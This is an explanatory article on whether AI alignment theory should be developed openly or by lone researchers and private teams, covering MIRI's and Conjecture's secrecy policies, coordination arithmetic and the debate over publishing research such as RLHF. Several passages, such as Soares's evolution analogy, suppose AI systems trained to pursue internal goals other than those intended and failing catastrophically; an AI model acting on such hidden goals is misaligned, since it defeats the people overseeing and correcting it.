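# Openness versus solitary work in AI alignment research

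## What do openness and solitary work mean in alignment research?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its designers or users intend. Some alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. Others work on alignment theory, the conceptual and mathematical part of the subject. They ask what it means for a machine to have a goal, or when training will produce the goal the trainers intended. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety.

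Alignment theorists disagree about how to develop their theory. Some want to do it in public, where any reader can find the mistakes and build on the rest. Others have favoured a small private team or one exceptional researcher working alone. They think the central insight has to form in a single mind, that criticism distracts, or that published results may help somebody else build a dangerous system.

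Some of the theory is close to ordinary machine learning. *Learning Theory*, a public research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), starts from the fact that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting, perhaps because the inputs have changed or the reward signal was wrong. The institute wants mathematical results that predict these failures or prove that some guarantees are impossible.

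Other work is much further from actual machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, developed logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, readily admitted in *2018 Update* (2018) that machine learning researchers have no practical use for it. He valued it as "deconfusion", MIRI's word for making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense. His example is infinity. A ten-year-old who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and wonder why 8 is now 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were similarly confused. Later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts that students can now learn without Georg Cantor's talent.

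Soares also expected much of this work to be serial, meaning that its steps must be done in order and adding people does not speed it up. Some confusions clear up only after others have.

### Why writers disagree about the core problem

Alignment researchers often speak of "the core problem", meaning the part of alignment that someone must solve before people build systems more capable than themselves, but they disagree about which part that is.

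For Soares, alignment concerns what a system aims at. Evolution selected for genes that spread but produced a species that likes video games and uses birth control. He feared that today's training methods, which gradually adjust a model until it scores well, would likewise produce systems whose internal targets differ from the ones the trainers selected for. Avoiding that would take a much more exact understanding of words like "optimization" and "aiming", and in 2018 he thought nobody could yet state the problem precisely.

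In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Steven Byrnes guesses that large language models will level off before they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the dangerous systems will instead run something like the human brain's learning algorithm. The core problem would then be that the programmers of such a system will have a slot in their code labelled "reward function" and won't know what to put in it.

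In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) distrusts neat accounts of the problem. He has worked on it for about a decade and thinks minds are too large and strange for researchers who keep to tidy mathematical or empirical questions. He tells newcomers that no list of the real problems exists, and that they could read everything written on the subject without finding one. Many people who work with current models would point to a different difficulty. Developers train these models partly on human ratings of their answers, and that method stops working once the answers are too complicated for people to judge.

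This disagreement is partly about what kind of AI will be built, which nobody can settle yet, and partly about what would count as success. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, asks only for a significant chance that anybody survives, and considers even that too difficult. Other writers want AI that serves human values in some fuller sense. *An alignment journal*, which announced a new journal for the field, called alignment a "broad and often contested label".

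Any comparison between open and solitary work needs some measure of progress. Byrnes remarks that practically everyone in the field, himself included, believes many of the others are pursuing projects that would be pointless or harmful if they succeeded, and he assumes that others think this of his work. A claim that a lone researcher or a community has advanced on the core problem therefore depends on which problem the speaker considers core.

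### How many people, and who sees the work

People in this debate often conflate how many researchers do the work with who sees it and when. Einstein is the usual example of the lone genius, but he read other people's published physics and published his own, so his case may support working alone but doesn't support secrecy.

Work is solitary if one researcher does it without regular collaborators, whether or not they publish it. Work is closed if the people who did it withhold the results from outsiders, which a large team can do as well as a lone researcher. Work is open if they publish it early enough for outsiders to criticise it and build on it.

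The word "early" matters in that last definition because work that is public now may have been closed while other researchers were working on the same problem. In 2009, Yudkowsky had a theory of rational choice called timeless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it is running, wherever else that computation also runs. Readers of LessWrong, the web forum where he wrote, knew the theory existed but had to guess at much of its content. Wei Dai wrote in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) that he saw "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing soon, so he put together an alternative from ideas discussed on the forum and a few of his own. Yudkowsky later published the theory in *Timeless Decision Theory*, where he argued, among other things, that it leads to mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

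Byrnes is a good example of one person working in the open. He is a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, and posted at least three essays between late July and the end of August 2026. His annual review even lists the plans he has lost confidence in. But he is solitary only in a loose sense. A coworker, Seth Herd, caught a critical mistake in a 2025 draft by Byrnes, who then rethought and rewrote the whole piece. One commenter's patient questioning led directly to two more posts.

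MIRI is the obvious example of a team working in private. In 2018 it made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results stayed internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

| Combination | Example | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|
| One person in public | Byrnes on brain-like AGI | Essays as he writes them, doubts included |
| One person in private | Yudkowsky on timeless decision theory, before he set it out | Mentions and hints |
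| A team in private | MIRI under the policy that Soares announced | Whatever MIRI chose to release |
| A public community | The LessWrong discussion of decision theory that Dai drew on | The whole discussion, as it happened |

Plenty of work falls between these rows. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (Conjecture, 2022) describes how staff at an AI safety company can mark each project as secret, private or public. They share secret projects with selected individuals and private ones with selected groups, and they may discuss public ones with anyone, using discretion.

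Conjecture's reasoning also shows that the two questions, though separate, affect each other. If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, they all keep it with probability *p* to the power *n*. For thirty people, a reliability of 99% each gives a 74% chance that nothing leaks. At 95% each the chance is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. Real leaks are surely not independent, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but larger groups are clearly more likely to leak. Anyone who wants secrecy therefore has a reason to keep the group small, even if the research would go better with more people.

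### What makes the choice harder than in most sciences

The systems that most worry alignment researchers do not exist yet. Researchers experiment on current models, then argue about how far the results will apply to later ones. Byrnes, who turned from neuroscience to alignment in 2025, compared the change to wading through mud. One reason he gives is that neuroscience questions come with a great deal of experimental evidence, while nobody has a brain-like AGI to examine. A chemist working alone can learn that a theory is wrong when a reaction fails, but an alignment theorist may have little except argument to check an idea against, and without colleagues must rely on their own arguments.

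Proof helps less than one might hope, because a valid proof can establish the wrong thing if it rests on a specification error, a formal definition that fails to capture what was meant. Suppose somebody proves that a system will never take an action it classes as harmful. Even if every step is correct, the theorem does not protect things people care about that the system's definition of harm leaves out.

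When a learning system misbehaves today, its developers turn it off, try to fix the problem and run it again. Byrnes expects that loop to stop working at some level of capability and to start failing catastrophically. On this view, alignment researchers may not get to learn from the most important failure. Not everyone in the field is so pessimistic, and Byrnes himself notes that many colleagues put the odds of humanity surviving superintelligence at 50% or higher. To the extent one accepts this worry, it is a reason to have as many critics as possible check a theory before anyone relies on it, since an error could be fatal. It is also a reason to limit who reads ideas that could be fatal if leaked.

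Soares uses two pieces of mathematics to explain how an idea about safety could be dangerous to leak. In interval arithmetic, a program stores a lower and an upper bound in place of each number, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 is something between 2 and 3. This keeps rounding errors from growing unnoticed, but it doesn't make computers faster. An alignment result like this would be safe to spread, and Soares would want to spread it widely. But a result could also resemble probability theory, in which case it might help capabilities research too. One can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability, yet probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares's concern is that nobody can tell which kind of result an insight is on the day someone has it, and working out its consequences may take five or ten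 years.

Alignment researchers use "exfohazard" for information that does harm when it spreads beyond those who hold it. The term comes from Yudkowsky's *Don't use "infohazard" for collectively destructive info* (2022). He wanted to keep "infohazard" for information that hurts the person who learns it, such as a spoiler for a novel that person is halfway through. The DNA sequence of smallpox doesn't hurt the person who reads it, but society would still prefer that nobody had it. A commenter suggested "outfohazard", which Yudkowsky changed to "exfohazard". Usage remains inconsistent. Another commenter pointed out that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in the broader sense, and the "infohazards" in Conjecture's policy are mostly exfohazards.

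### Where the work appears, and who keeps it private

Much public alignment theory appears first on the Alignment Forum, a website that opened in 2018. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015 according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, in a version from about 2021, counted between 50 and 100 members who could post without review and promote other people's posts. A non-member's post goes up on LessWrong at once for anyone to discuss, and Alignment Forum reviewers decide within three days whether to carry it too. In a discussion under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator said that the site accepts almost no membership applications and prefers to invite people. Outsiders can still read and answer the work, which is the kind of openness that matters most here, but a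 fairly small group decides what appears under the forum's name.

More formal papers go to the preprint server arXiv, machine learning conferences and their workshops, and specialist meetings such as ILIAD, a conference series on mathematical approaches to alignment. The quality of review varies a good deal across these venues. The organisers of the Alignment Journal set it up as a peer-reviewed journal because they thought none of these venues was the field's natural home.

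In 2026 the Alignment Journal named its editors and began inviting selected papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The editors want claims that would still matter without reference to any particular model or dataset, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They also want refutations and failed formalisations. They require authors to post a preprint under their own names before submitting, so the public can usually read a paper before the journal decides whether to accept it.

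Private work is harder to survey. MIRI and Conjecture announced their policies, but much of the other private work seems to be shared through personal acquaintance. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* describes informal networks of researchers who pass Google documents to one another, and its author had asked around and found no better system. A researcher outside the network can't tell whether such a document has had several careful readers or none.

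## Why have some argued that one researcher or a small private team should solve the core problem?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his institute proposed, in several versions, that a few very able people should work on the core problem together and keep at least part of the work private. No well-known advocate of private alignment research seems to have written that one person should solve it alone. Some people do believe that the decisive insight will come to a single person, even if others help before and after. That belief is compatible with a large public field, since nobody knows in advance who that person will be.

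### From an open-source plan to a private team

Shortly before MIRI began in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky wanted something close to the opposite of a private team. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described how to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, each time using the intelligence it has gained. He wanted one by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he expected nanotechnology to give people the means to wipe out humanity and thought a superhuman AI could prevent that.

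A nonprofit would employ one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen people later. Volunteers would do much of the programming in the open, as they had for the Linux operating system. Yudkowsky thought a project that tried to "go it alone" would use up its money writing and debugging a few simple algorithms. He argued that a brilliant idea in an open project attracts more programmers, some of whom bring ideas of their own, whereas in a closed project it means more work for the same staff.

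Yudkowsky withdrew most of this in a note he added after the institute's founding. The institute no longer planned to use open-source development, and a private research team would design the seed AI. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. He kept the older strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected.

The early case for a private team rested partly on optimism about the size of the job. Yudkowsky later became one of the most pessimistic people in the field, and by his early reasoning, a harder problem was a reason to go back to involving many people. However, he was planning to build an AI at the time, which is a different job from working out how to align one.

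In July 2001 someone on a mailing list asked why the institute didn't start a project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers develop software together. Could ten or twenty part-time helpers do any harm? Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, was willing to open-source some tools but not the AI itself, and gave three reasons:

1. Open source works best when developers already understand what they are building. Linux was not the first version of Unix.
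2. Volunteers rarely join until there is running code that does something impressive, and a general AI might need an enormous amount of code before it did anything at all.
3. Open source suits loosely connected people who are only roughly in step, while an AI would probably need "a very tightly knit team", especially early on.

These reasons are about how to organise a software project, not about danger, and some apply to alignment theory better than others. Alignment theorists do lack an earlier Unix to copy, since they can't agree on what the core problem is. But a theoretical idea can attract collaborators without running code, as with the decision theory that Wei Dai assembled in 2009 from ideas on a public forum. The remaining claim, about tightly knit teams, needs an argument about how much effort coordination takes.

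### "Just go do it"

By 2013 the institute had become MIRI, and it was working on what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it modifies itself. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, kept talking with two friends about MIRI's strategy, which they thought was bad. The friends were the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky arranged for them to put their objections to Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of the meeting.

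Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem by itself and that he didn't expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". MIRI would gather people who could map the theoretical problems that had to be solved to build a Friendly AI, and find the money to pay them.

In practice, this was more open than the slogan suggests. Yudkowsky's next task was to describe a set of open problems as fast as he could, perhaps drafting them first on Facebook. Paul Christiano had developed a theory of probability and logic out of a MIRI workshop. He had just presented it at Harvard and was writing it up for a journal.

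Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly try to build its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organisation, or supply public goods, meaning results that anybody could use. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope that, thirty years later, he could hand a random AGI project results that would make its system safe. He thought the people running the project would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. He added that the project didn't have to be based at MIRI, so he wasn't claiming that only MIRI could do it.

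Much of the disagreement was about engineering. Yudkowsky thought that designers who start from an architecture for safety can be less strict about some of the parts. For instance, he was fairly comfortable with adding a vision system that someone else had trained by ordinary statistical learning. He was much more pessimistic about designers who start with a powerful system and try to add safety afterwards, because an error in how a system modifies itself can permanently distort its purpose.

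Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety work researchers do, the later in development someone can add safety measures. Building safety in from the start takes the least technical work but requires persuading the builders early. Amodei doubted that having perceptual parts nobody could fully interpret was enough to make a system dangerous, since the AI might come to understand those parts and their limits itself.

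The answer to Karnofsky's question depends heavily on whether Yudkowsky or Steinhardt was right about this. If safety has to shape a system from the first design decisions, the people with the theory need to build it themselves or work very closely with the builders, and a single trusted project makes sense. If builders can add safety later, a published theorem could help any of them, and it matters much less where its author works. Today's leading companies do much of their safety training after a model has already learned most of what it can do. This is bad for everyone if Yudkowsky was right, but it makes public results useful if Steinhardt was.

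### Rare talent

The usual argument for relying on a few people starts from the claim that very few can contribute to the core problem. A contributor has to understand what the problem is, be talented enough to make progress on it, and care enough to work on it seriously. Progress therefore depends on the few people who meet all three conditions, and adding others does little.

Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that he wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" working on the technical problems and also thinking about strategy. He believed technical research attracted such people more easily than strategy research. Steinhardt thought this was oversimplified. He said that people have different relevant skills, and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

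Even if Muehlhauser was right, the argument doesn't obviously favour private work. Ability may be hard to change, but public writing can explain the problem to able people who have never heard of it and give them a reason to care. A group that works in private has to find those people some other way.

The argument also raises the question of who has the talent, which led to a bitter dispute on LessWrong in 2010. In *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, the pseudonymous multifoliaterose (2010) complained that Yudkowsky appeared to think himself close to the most important person in human history. According to the post, nobody could have good reason to believe this about themselves before doing something that visibly changed humanity's fate. The evidence that Yudkowsky held this belief was thin. It was largely that he had not denied it when a commenter attributed it to him, and multifoliaterose soon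 added that Yudkowsky had publicly doubted his own abilities elsewhere. In 2014 multifoliaterose added that the post was needlessly negative and that its criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

In the comments under *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, a critic wrote the words "only I can achieve it" in an example of a belief that would be hard to call sane. Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky didn't consider himself irreplaceable. In this commenter's view, some other team could do the job, and if Yudkowsky's early death doomed the world, that would be because nobody else had tried. Yudkowsky himself objected that multifoliaterose had ruled out a conclusion because of what it would imply about a person's psychology, and had then reasoned backwards to the facts about AI.

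In a long reply to multifoliaterose, one commenter argued that people can think their work on Friendly AI is unusually important without rating their own talent highly. They must believe that the world is in danger, that Friendly AI is possible, that it would help, and that their work contributes to it. Only the last belief is about themselves, and if the others are true, even a small contribution matters a great deal. The commenter still considered Yudkowsky overconfident about his technical contribution, and didn't expect him or anyone else then working on the problem to solve all of it.

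Multifoliaterose also put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. A commenter who thought one in ten thousand was already conservative pointed out that a little doubt changes such a number greatly. If someone gives 90% weight to the one-in-a-billion estimate and 10% to the other, the average is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in a hundred thousand, which is ten thousand times the original figure. Nobody could have defended these numbers very well, but the arithmetic is right. Someone who is nearly certain that a particular researcher will succeed has the same problem.

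A more useful criticism in that thread came from a commenter who was worried about the institute's isolation from universities and other bodies with relevant expertise, rather than about Yudkowsky's confidence. The commenter thought this meant nobody was testing its ideas stringently enough. Others replied by listing its academic papers and pointing to its connection to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Even an exceptional researcher can be wrong for a long time if their work gets little outside testing.

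The closest thing to a claim that one person should solve the problem is a second-hand remark in the discussion under Wei Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013). A participant said that Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely Yudkowsky was to solve the relevant problems, but not about how likely anybody else was to. This is an opponent's summary of a prediction about who would succeed, and someone can believe that only one person is likely to succeed without believing that others should be kept from trying.

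Someone who believes talent is scarce could also conclude that alignment needs far more of it than a small team could hold. Some of the people who rate the problem as hardest think it would take hundreds of researchers of a calibre rare even among professional mathematicians. Such a group might succeed even if each member would have little chance alone, just as two people can often carry a piano upstairs that neither could move. Adding up the members' separate chances therefore doesn't give the group's chance of success.

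### Whether the theory must fit in one head

The parts of a theory of how to align a powerful mind might depend on one another so closely that changing the definition of a goal changes how a decision or self-modification should be defined. If so, and if only someone who holds all the parts in mind at once will notice those consequences, the theory has to come from one person, or from two or three who talk constantly.

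Nobody seems to have set out the argument for alignment in quite this form. Yudkowsky's early remark about a tightly knit team is similar, and his exchange with Dai contains another part of the argument. Yudkowsky expected the real answers to hard philosophical problems to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusions. Dai didn't see what length had to do with difficulty. He gave the example of whether P equals NP, roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The answer is yes or no, and mathematicians have failed to find it for decades. He also doubted that the justification for a philosophical answer would fit on a page, or that anyone knew how to justify one the way a proof justifies a theorem.

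Dai's reply seems right. One person's ability to understand a finished theory is weak evidence about how many people it takes to produce it. Generations of mathematicians, for example, developed the theory of infinity that students now learn.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks minds are large and their parts are interdependent. That interdependence is a reason to want one person who understands the whole, though a mind may be too large for anyone to do so.

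### What coordination costs

People who work together have to explain things to each other, settle disagreements and wait for one another. If every pair in a group of *n* people has to coordinate, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four people and 435 for thirty. When a project can't be divided into separate pieces, adding people eventually creates more coordination work than the labour they contribute, so the best team is small.

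A young field also has no agreed way to measure success, so newcomers may drift towards whatever is easiest to measure. Supervising them takes up the time of the people with the best chance of making progress.

These coordination problems arise among people who have to agree with each other, though, and most open work doesn't require agreement. A theorist who posts an essay can have a thousand readers without coordinating with them, and one of them may find a fatal error. The theorist only has to spend time reading replies and deciding which to answer. Rival groups that never speak don't have to coordinate either. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason to limit the size of a team than the size of a field.

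Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI, gave a different reason for a small team. He said a primary purpose of organising one was to create a group that could stop. Dai quotes him as expecting such a team to abandon any design it could not show to be safe. A few people who trust each other would plausibly find this easier than a large organisation with investors or rivals.

This argument mainly supports limiting who builds an AI, and Dai doubted that it supported even that. A Friendly AI design would rest on many philosophical assumptions, some of which the AI might make permanent. Philosophers have fully solved almost none of their significant problems, so a team with very high standards of proof should expect never to meet them, and Dai asked what the point of trying was. He worried less that Yudkowsky would waste his donors' money than that he would get the answers wrong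 and believe they were right. Whether a lone researcher could detect such an error is a separate question from who should do the work.

### Serial work, with numbers

Serial work limits how much extra people can speed up a project. Suppose, for example, that the core problem takes 8 years of serial steps, and then 12 researcher-years of work that people can divide among themselves. With *n* equally able researchers, the project takes 8 + 12/*n* years. One person would need 20 years, four would need 11, and a thousand would still need slightly more than 8. The project can't take less than 8 years, however many people join.

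In this example, adding people never slows the work down, so serial work alone gives no reason to prefer a lone researcher. It means only that each additional person helps less. Going from one researcher to four saves nine years, and going from four to twelve saves only two more.

The case for a small team arises when coordination slows a project. Suppose each pair of colleagues delays it by a twentieth of a year, or about 18 days.

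| Researchers | Years without coordination costs | Pairs | Years with coordination costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 11 | 6 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 10.75 |
| 12 | 9 | 66 | 12.3 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 190 | 18.1 |

The best team size is now six, and twenty people do little better than one. If each pair lost more time to coordination, the best team would be smaller. But two people who lost no time to coordination would finish in 14 years, so one person would be faster only if coordination delayed the pair by more than six years. That is hard to believe if the two are equally able and get on. If the second person can't do the work at all, any delay makes the pair slower than one person alone. The case for a single researcher therefore depends on the claim that talent is extremely rare, not just on serial work and coordination delays.

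The deadline can matter more than the size of the team. If someone else builds a dangerous AI in ten years, six people with no coordination costs would finish just in time, and one person would finish ten years late. If someone builds it in seven years, no team of any size would finish in time. Anyone who thinks the work is mostly serial has strong reasons to start early and to avoid anything that brings dangerous AI closer, which may include publishing some kinds of results.

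The example also treats the 8 years as plain labour. One person might spend some of that time slowly rebuilding a set of concepts, and interruptions could make that take longer. This is a decent reason to let a researcher work alone for a few years, but not to withhold the results afterward.

### Betting on one attempt

So far the example has assumed that the researchers know which steps to take. If they don't, a lone researcher may spend eight years on the wrong ones. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding the right approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% with five independent attempts and 65% with ten. These chances are lower if the attempts share mistaken assumptions, which is likely when everyone has learned the subject from the same few essays.

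Independent attempts also provide some evidence about whether an answer is right. Dai independently came up with some of the same ideas in decision theory as Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky said that the writer Gary Drescher had solved the problem of free will in the same way he had. Such agreement isn't proof, since clever people with similar backgrounds can make the same mistake, but a funder who backs one researcher and discourages the rest won't get this evidence.

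Such a funder also has to choose the right person with very little evidence. Dai recalled that Yudkowsky often used to say he had solved metaethics, the question of what moral claims mean and could make them true. When Dai read the solution, he was thoroughly dissatisfied and wrote several posts explaining why. Yudkowsky wasn't much troubled by philosophers' general record, because he thought they used methods unlike any he would try. He said he would be nervous if Drescher had spent decades failing to solve one of Yudkowsky's remaining problems with the methods Yudkowsky meant to use.

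Dai then asked who else Yudkowsky would count as similar to himself, and whether Dai qualified. This is a good question for any researcher who asks for this much trust, because if almost nobody else is comparable, other people's successes and failures aren't evidence about the researcher, and the funder has only the researcher's own judgment to rely on.

A field can make the same bet without any funder deciding to, if its members adopt one person's opinions because he seems to have thought about the subject the longest. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) questioned how much weight people should give Yudkowsky's views about AI risk. After a long public discussion, its author conceded that the post should have either dropped its overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly.

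### Closed projects in 2021, and advice to researchers now

By 2021 Yudkowsky no longer thought that a small group of cooperating projects could prevent disaster. In a discussion that MIRI published, he said his outlook was grim mainly because of technical difficulties, rather than people's failure to coordinate. Even if the social situation were vastly better, he said, there was "nothing that a handful of socially coordinated projects can do" to stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone between three months and two years later.

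The plan of 2000 had depended on a private team finishing first. In 2021 Yudkowsky was saying, in effect, that finishing first would not be enough, because nobody knew how to use the lead to stop everyone else. He was no more hopeful about major governments, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over the matter. Still, the best-known advocate of the small team had stopped presenting it as a likely way to succeed. MIRI was by then keeping much of its research private, partly because of concerns about leaks and concentration that were separate from any hope of winning a race.

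Recent advice to individual researchers is a milder version of the older view. Benson-Tilsen advises people who want to work on the core problems to study what others have learned but defer to them as little as possible, especially on the background questions that determine what they will spend years thinking about. He expects these researchers to have less funding, less mentorship and fewer collaborators than people who choose problems that are easier to explain.

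A person can do his main exercise alone, by inventing a complete proposal for a safe and useful AGI and then trying to find the fundamental reason it can't work. He suggests breaking five proposals, doing something else for a while, then inventing and breaking one or two more, and also breaking some from the literature. He thinks people should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He also thinks beginners should start with whole proposals, because someone who works only on one component can keep assuming that the hard part is somewhere else. Mentors, in his view, should keep their advice abstract, so that students have room to find ways of thinking that the mentor doesn't have.

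All of this is advice about thinking for oneself, not a call to work in secret or a claim that one person will be enough. In the comments, he compares alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. He says most theoretical work of the MIRI kind resembles mathematicians playing around, which would eventually lead to calculus but take a very long time. He imagines that some other approach could get there much sooner, but says that neither he nor, as far as he can tell, anyone else knows what it is.

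Benson-Tilsen also doesn't urge people to take up the work. He thinks that stopping capabilities research is more important, and that raising human intelligence would be a better investment than working on the problem with the minds now available. He wrote his advice in a day, left out the caveats and the evidence, and told readers to look in the comments for critiques.

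## Does publishing alignment theory speed up dangerous AI?

Even if a small team is the best way to find the theory, that team could publish it. Anyone who wants to keep the results private must also argue that publishing them would help somebody build a dangerous system sooner.

Tamsin Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, makes that argument more bluntly than most. Leake co-founded Orthogonal, an organisation that works on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. The argument goes roughly like this:

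1. It is harder to build a superintelligence that does what people want than to build one that doesn't, so alignment researchers need more time than capabilities researchers.
2. What matters is who finishes first. Faster alignment research is no use if the same publications speed up capabilities research even more.
3. Many more people work on capabilities, and they have far more money.
4. Very little research helps only alignment, because a design for an aligned system is usually a few changes away from a design for an unaligned one.
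5. A typical published idea about AI therefore helps capabilities more, and its author should share it only with trusted alignment researchers.

Leake added that alignment researchers may be better than most at working out the ideas they need on their own. If so, publishing ideas helps capabilities researchers more than alignment researchers, because capabilities researchers were less likely to think of them.

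Leake also answered some common objections. To authors who say their contribution is too small to matter, Leake replied that a small push in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction. To those who say the idea is already public, Leake replied that plenty of public ideas get little attention, and a new post gives them more. Leake admitted that alignment would be harder to solve if nobody published, but thought this would still be better than the habit of posting everything. Leake knew of no infrastructure for sharing research privately, and suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves or, if they found that too difficult, stop thinking about AI and get into a video game.

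### An example with invented numbers

Suppose alignment researchers need 20 years to solve the core problem, and somebody will build dangerous AI in 15. The solution comes 5 years too late. Publishing shortens both timelines, and whether it helps depends on how much it shortens each.

| | Alignment solved after | Dangerous AI built after | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | 20 years | 15 years | 5 years |
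| Publishing cuts the times by 30% and 10% | 14 years | 13.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Publishing cuts the times by 10% and 15% | 18 years | 12.75 years | 5.25 years |
| Publishing cuts the times by 10% and 12% | 18 years | 13.2 years | 4.8 years |

In the last row, publishing shortens the time to dangerous AI by a larger percentage than the time to alignment, but the shortfall still shrinks, because 10% of 20 years is more than 12% of 15 years. With these starting times, publishing reduces the shortfall whenever its percentage effect on alignment is more than three quarters of its percentage effect on dangerous AI. If alignment takes longer, as Leake believes, a result can help capabilities by a somewhat larger percentage than it helps alignment and still be worth publishing.

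Dangerous AI comes first in every row, but a smaller shortfall still means a better chance that alignment comes first, because nobody knows either date to within several years. If these numbers were exact, a shortfall of six months would be as fatal as one of five years.

Publishing also leaves less time for efforts other than alignment theory. In the second row, dangerous AI comes a year and a half sooner, so governments have that much less time to agree on limits. Someone who has little hope for alignment theory and more for governments could reasonably prefer the first row.

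### Who gains more from a published idea

Leake's point about the number of capabilities researchers can also support publishing. A commenter under the post estimated that more than ten times as many people were trying to improve capabilities as safety. If the two groups are equally able, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10% even if every safety researcher switched to it full time. If ending publication halved the speed of safety research, the proportional change would be much larger.

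In the example above, if ending publication halved the speed of alignment research, the solution would take 40 years instead of 20. Dangerous AI would be delayed by less than two years, even if ending publication slowed capabilities research as much as removing a tenth of its researchers. The halving is only an assumption, and alignment researchers who stopped publishing would still talk to their colleagues. But losing one source of ideas hurts alignment research more, because it has few sources while capabilities research has many.

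Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made a similar estimate, which *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* quotes in full. It multiplies three guesses:

- Safety researchers make up between 1% and 10% of all AI researchers.
- If they ignore side effects when choosing projects, they speed up capabilities about 10% as much as they would by working on capabilities directly.
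- Speeding up capabilities by a month does about ten times as much harm as speeding up safety by a month does good.

If safety research helps capabilities 1% as much as capabilities research does, the harm is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10, or a hundredth of the benefit. At 10%, it is a tenth. The harm would cancel the benefit only if safety research helped capabilities as much as capabilities research does.

That estimate is an average over the whole field, and a single paper could be much worse. *The Security Mindset* tried to adapt it to individual publications by asking how many people would use a given paper for each purpose, and how much good or harm they would do with it. It acknowledged that hard numbers were essentially impossible to get, and that people's intuitions about their own important ideas are rarely honest.

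Another reason to doubt that alignment theory speeds up capabilities is that hardly anybody outside the field reads it. Most theoretical ideas in machine learning don't work, including many that sound good to intelligent people, and those that do usually take months to implement. Practitioners therefore tend to ignore an idea until they see an impressive demonstration. Several people made this point in reply to Leake, saying that ideas are easy to come up with and that the value lies in knowing which ones are correct, which usually takes experiments.

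I expect obscurity to protect most papers, but the reader to worry about may be a pioneer who already has a rough design for a new kind of AI and is searching obscure papers for the missing part. Authors can also lose their obscurity if they become famous or later build something impressive, because readers will then go back to everything they have written. And the theories most likely to help capabilities are those that are right about something important in how minds work, which are also the most likely to help alignment.

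Leake said in the comments that work on what to aim an AI at, rather than on how to make it aim there, tends to be good to publish. Leake's examples included decision theory and corrigibility, the study of systems that let people correct them. Leake thought some of this work could still backfire, and another commenter suspected that even the study of agency makes small contributions to capabilities. Still, the work Leake favored publishing covers a good deal of what alignment theorists do. Leake objected mainly to research on current kinds of AI, which has produced the two most disputed cases.

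### Training with human feedback

The first disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI before he left at the start of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in late 2022.

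In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a first step. He argued that researchers would learn more about how human feedback fails by building such a system and studying it than by arguing about it. He also noted that more ambitious methods use the same ingredients. In debate, for example, AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer that would otherwise be too hard to evaluate. He thought other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

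A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the effect was much larger. They estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. He thought ChatGPT was popular because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't realised how good language models had become.

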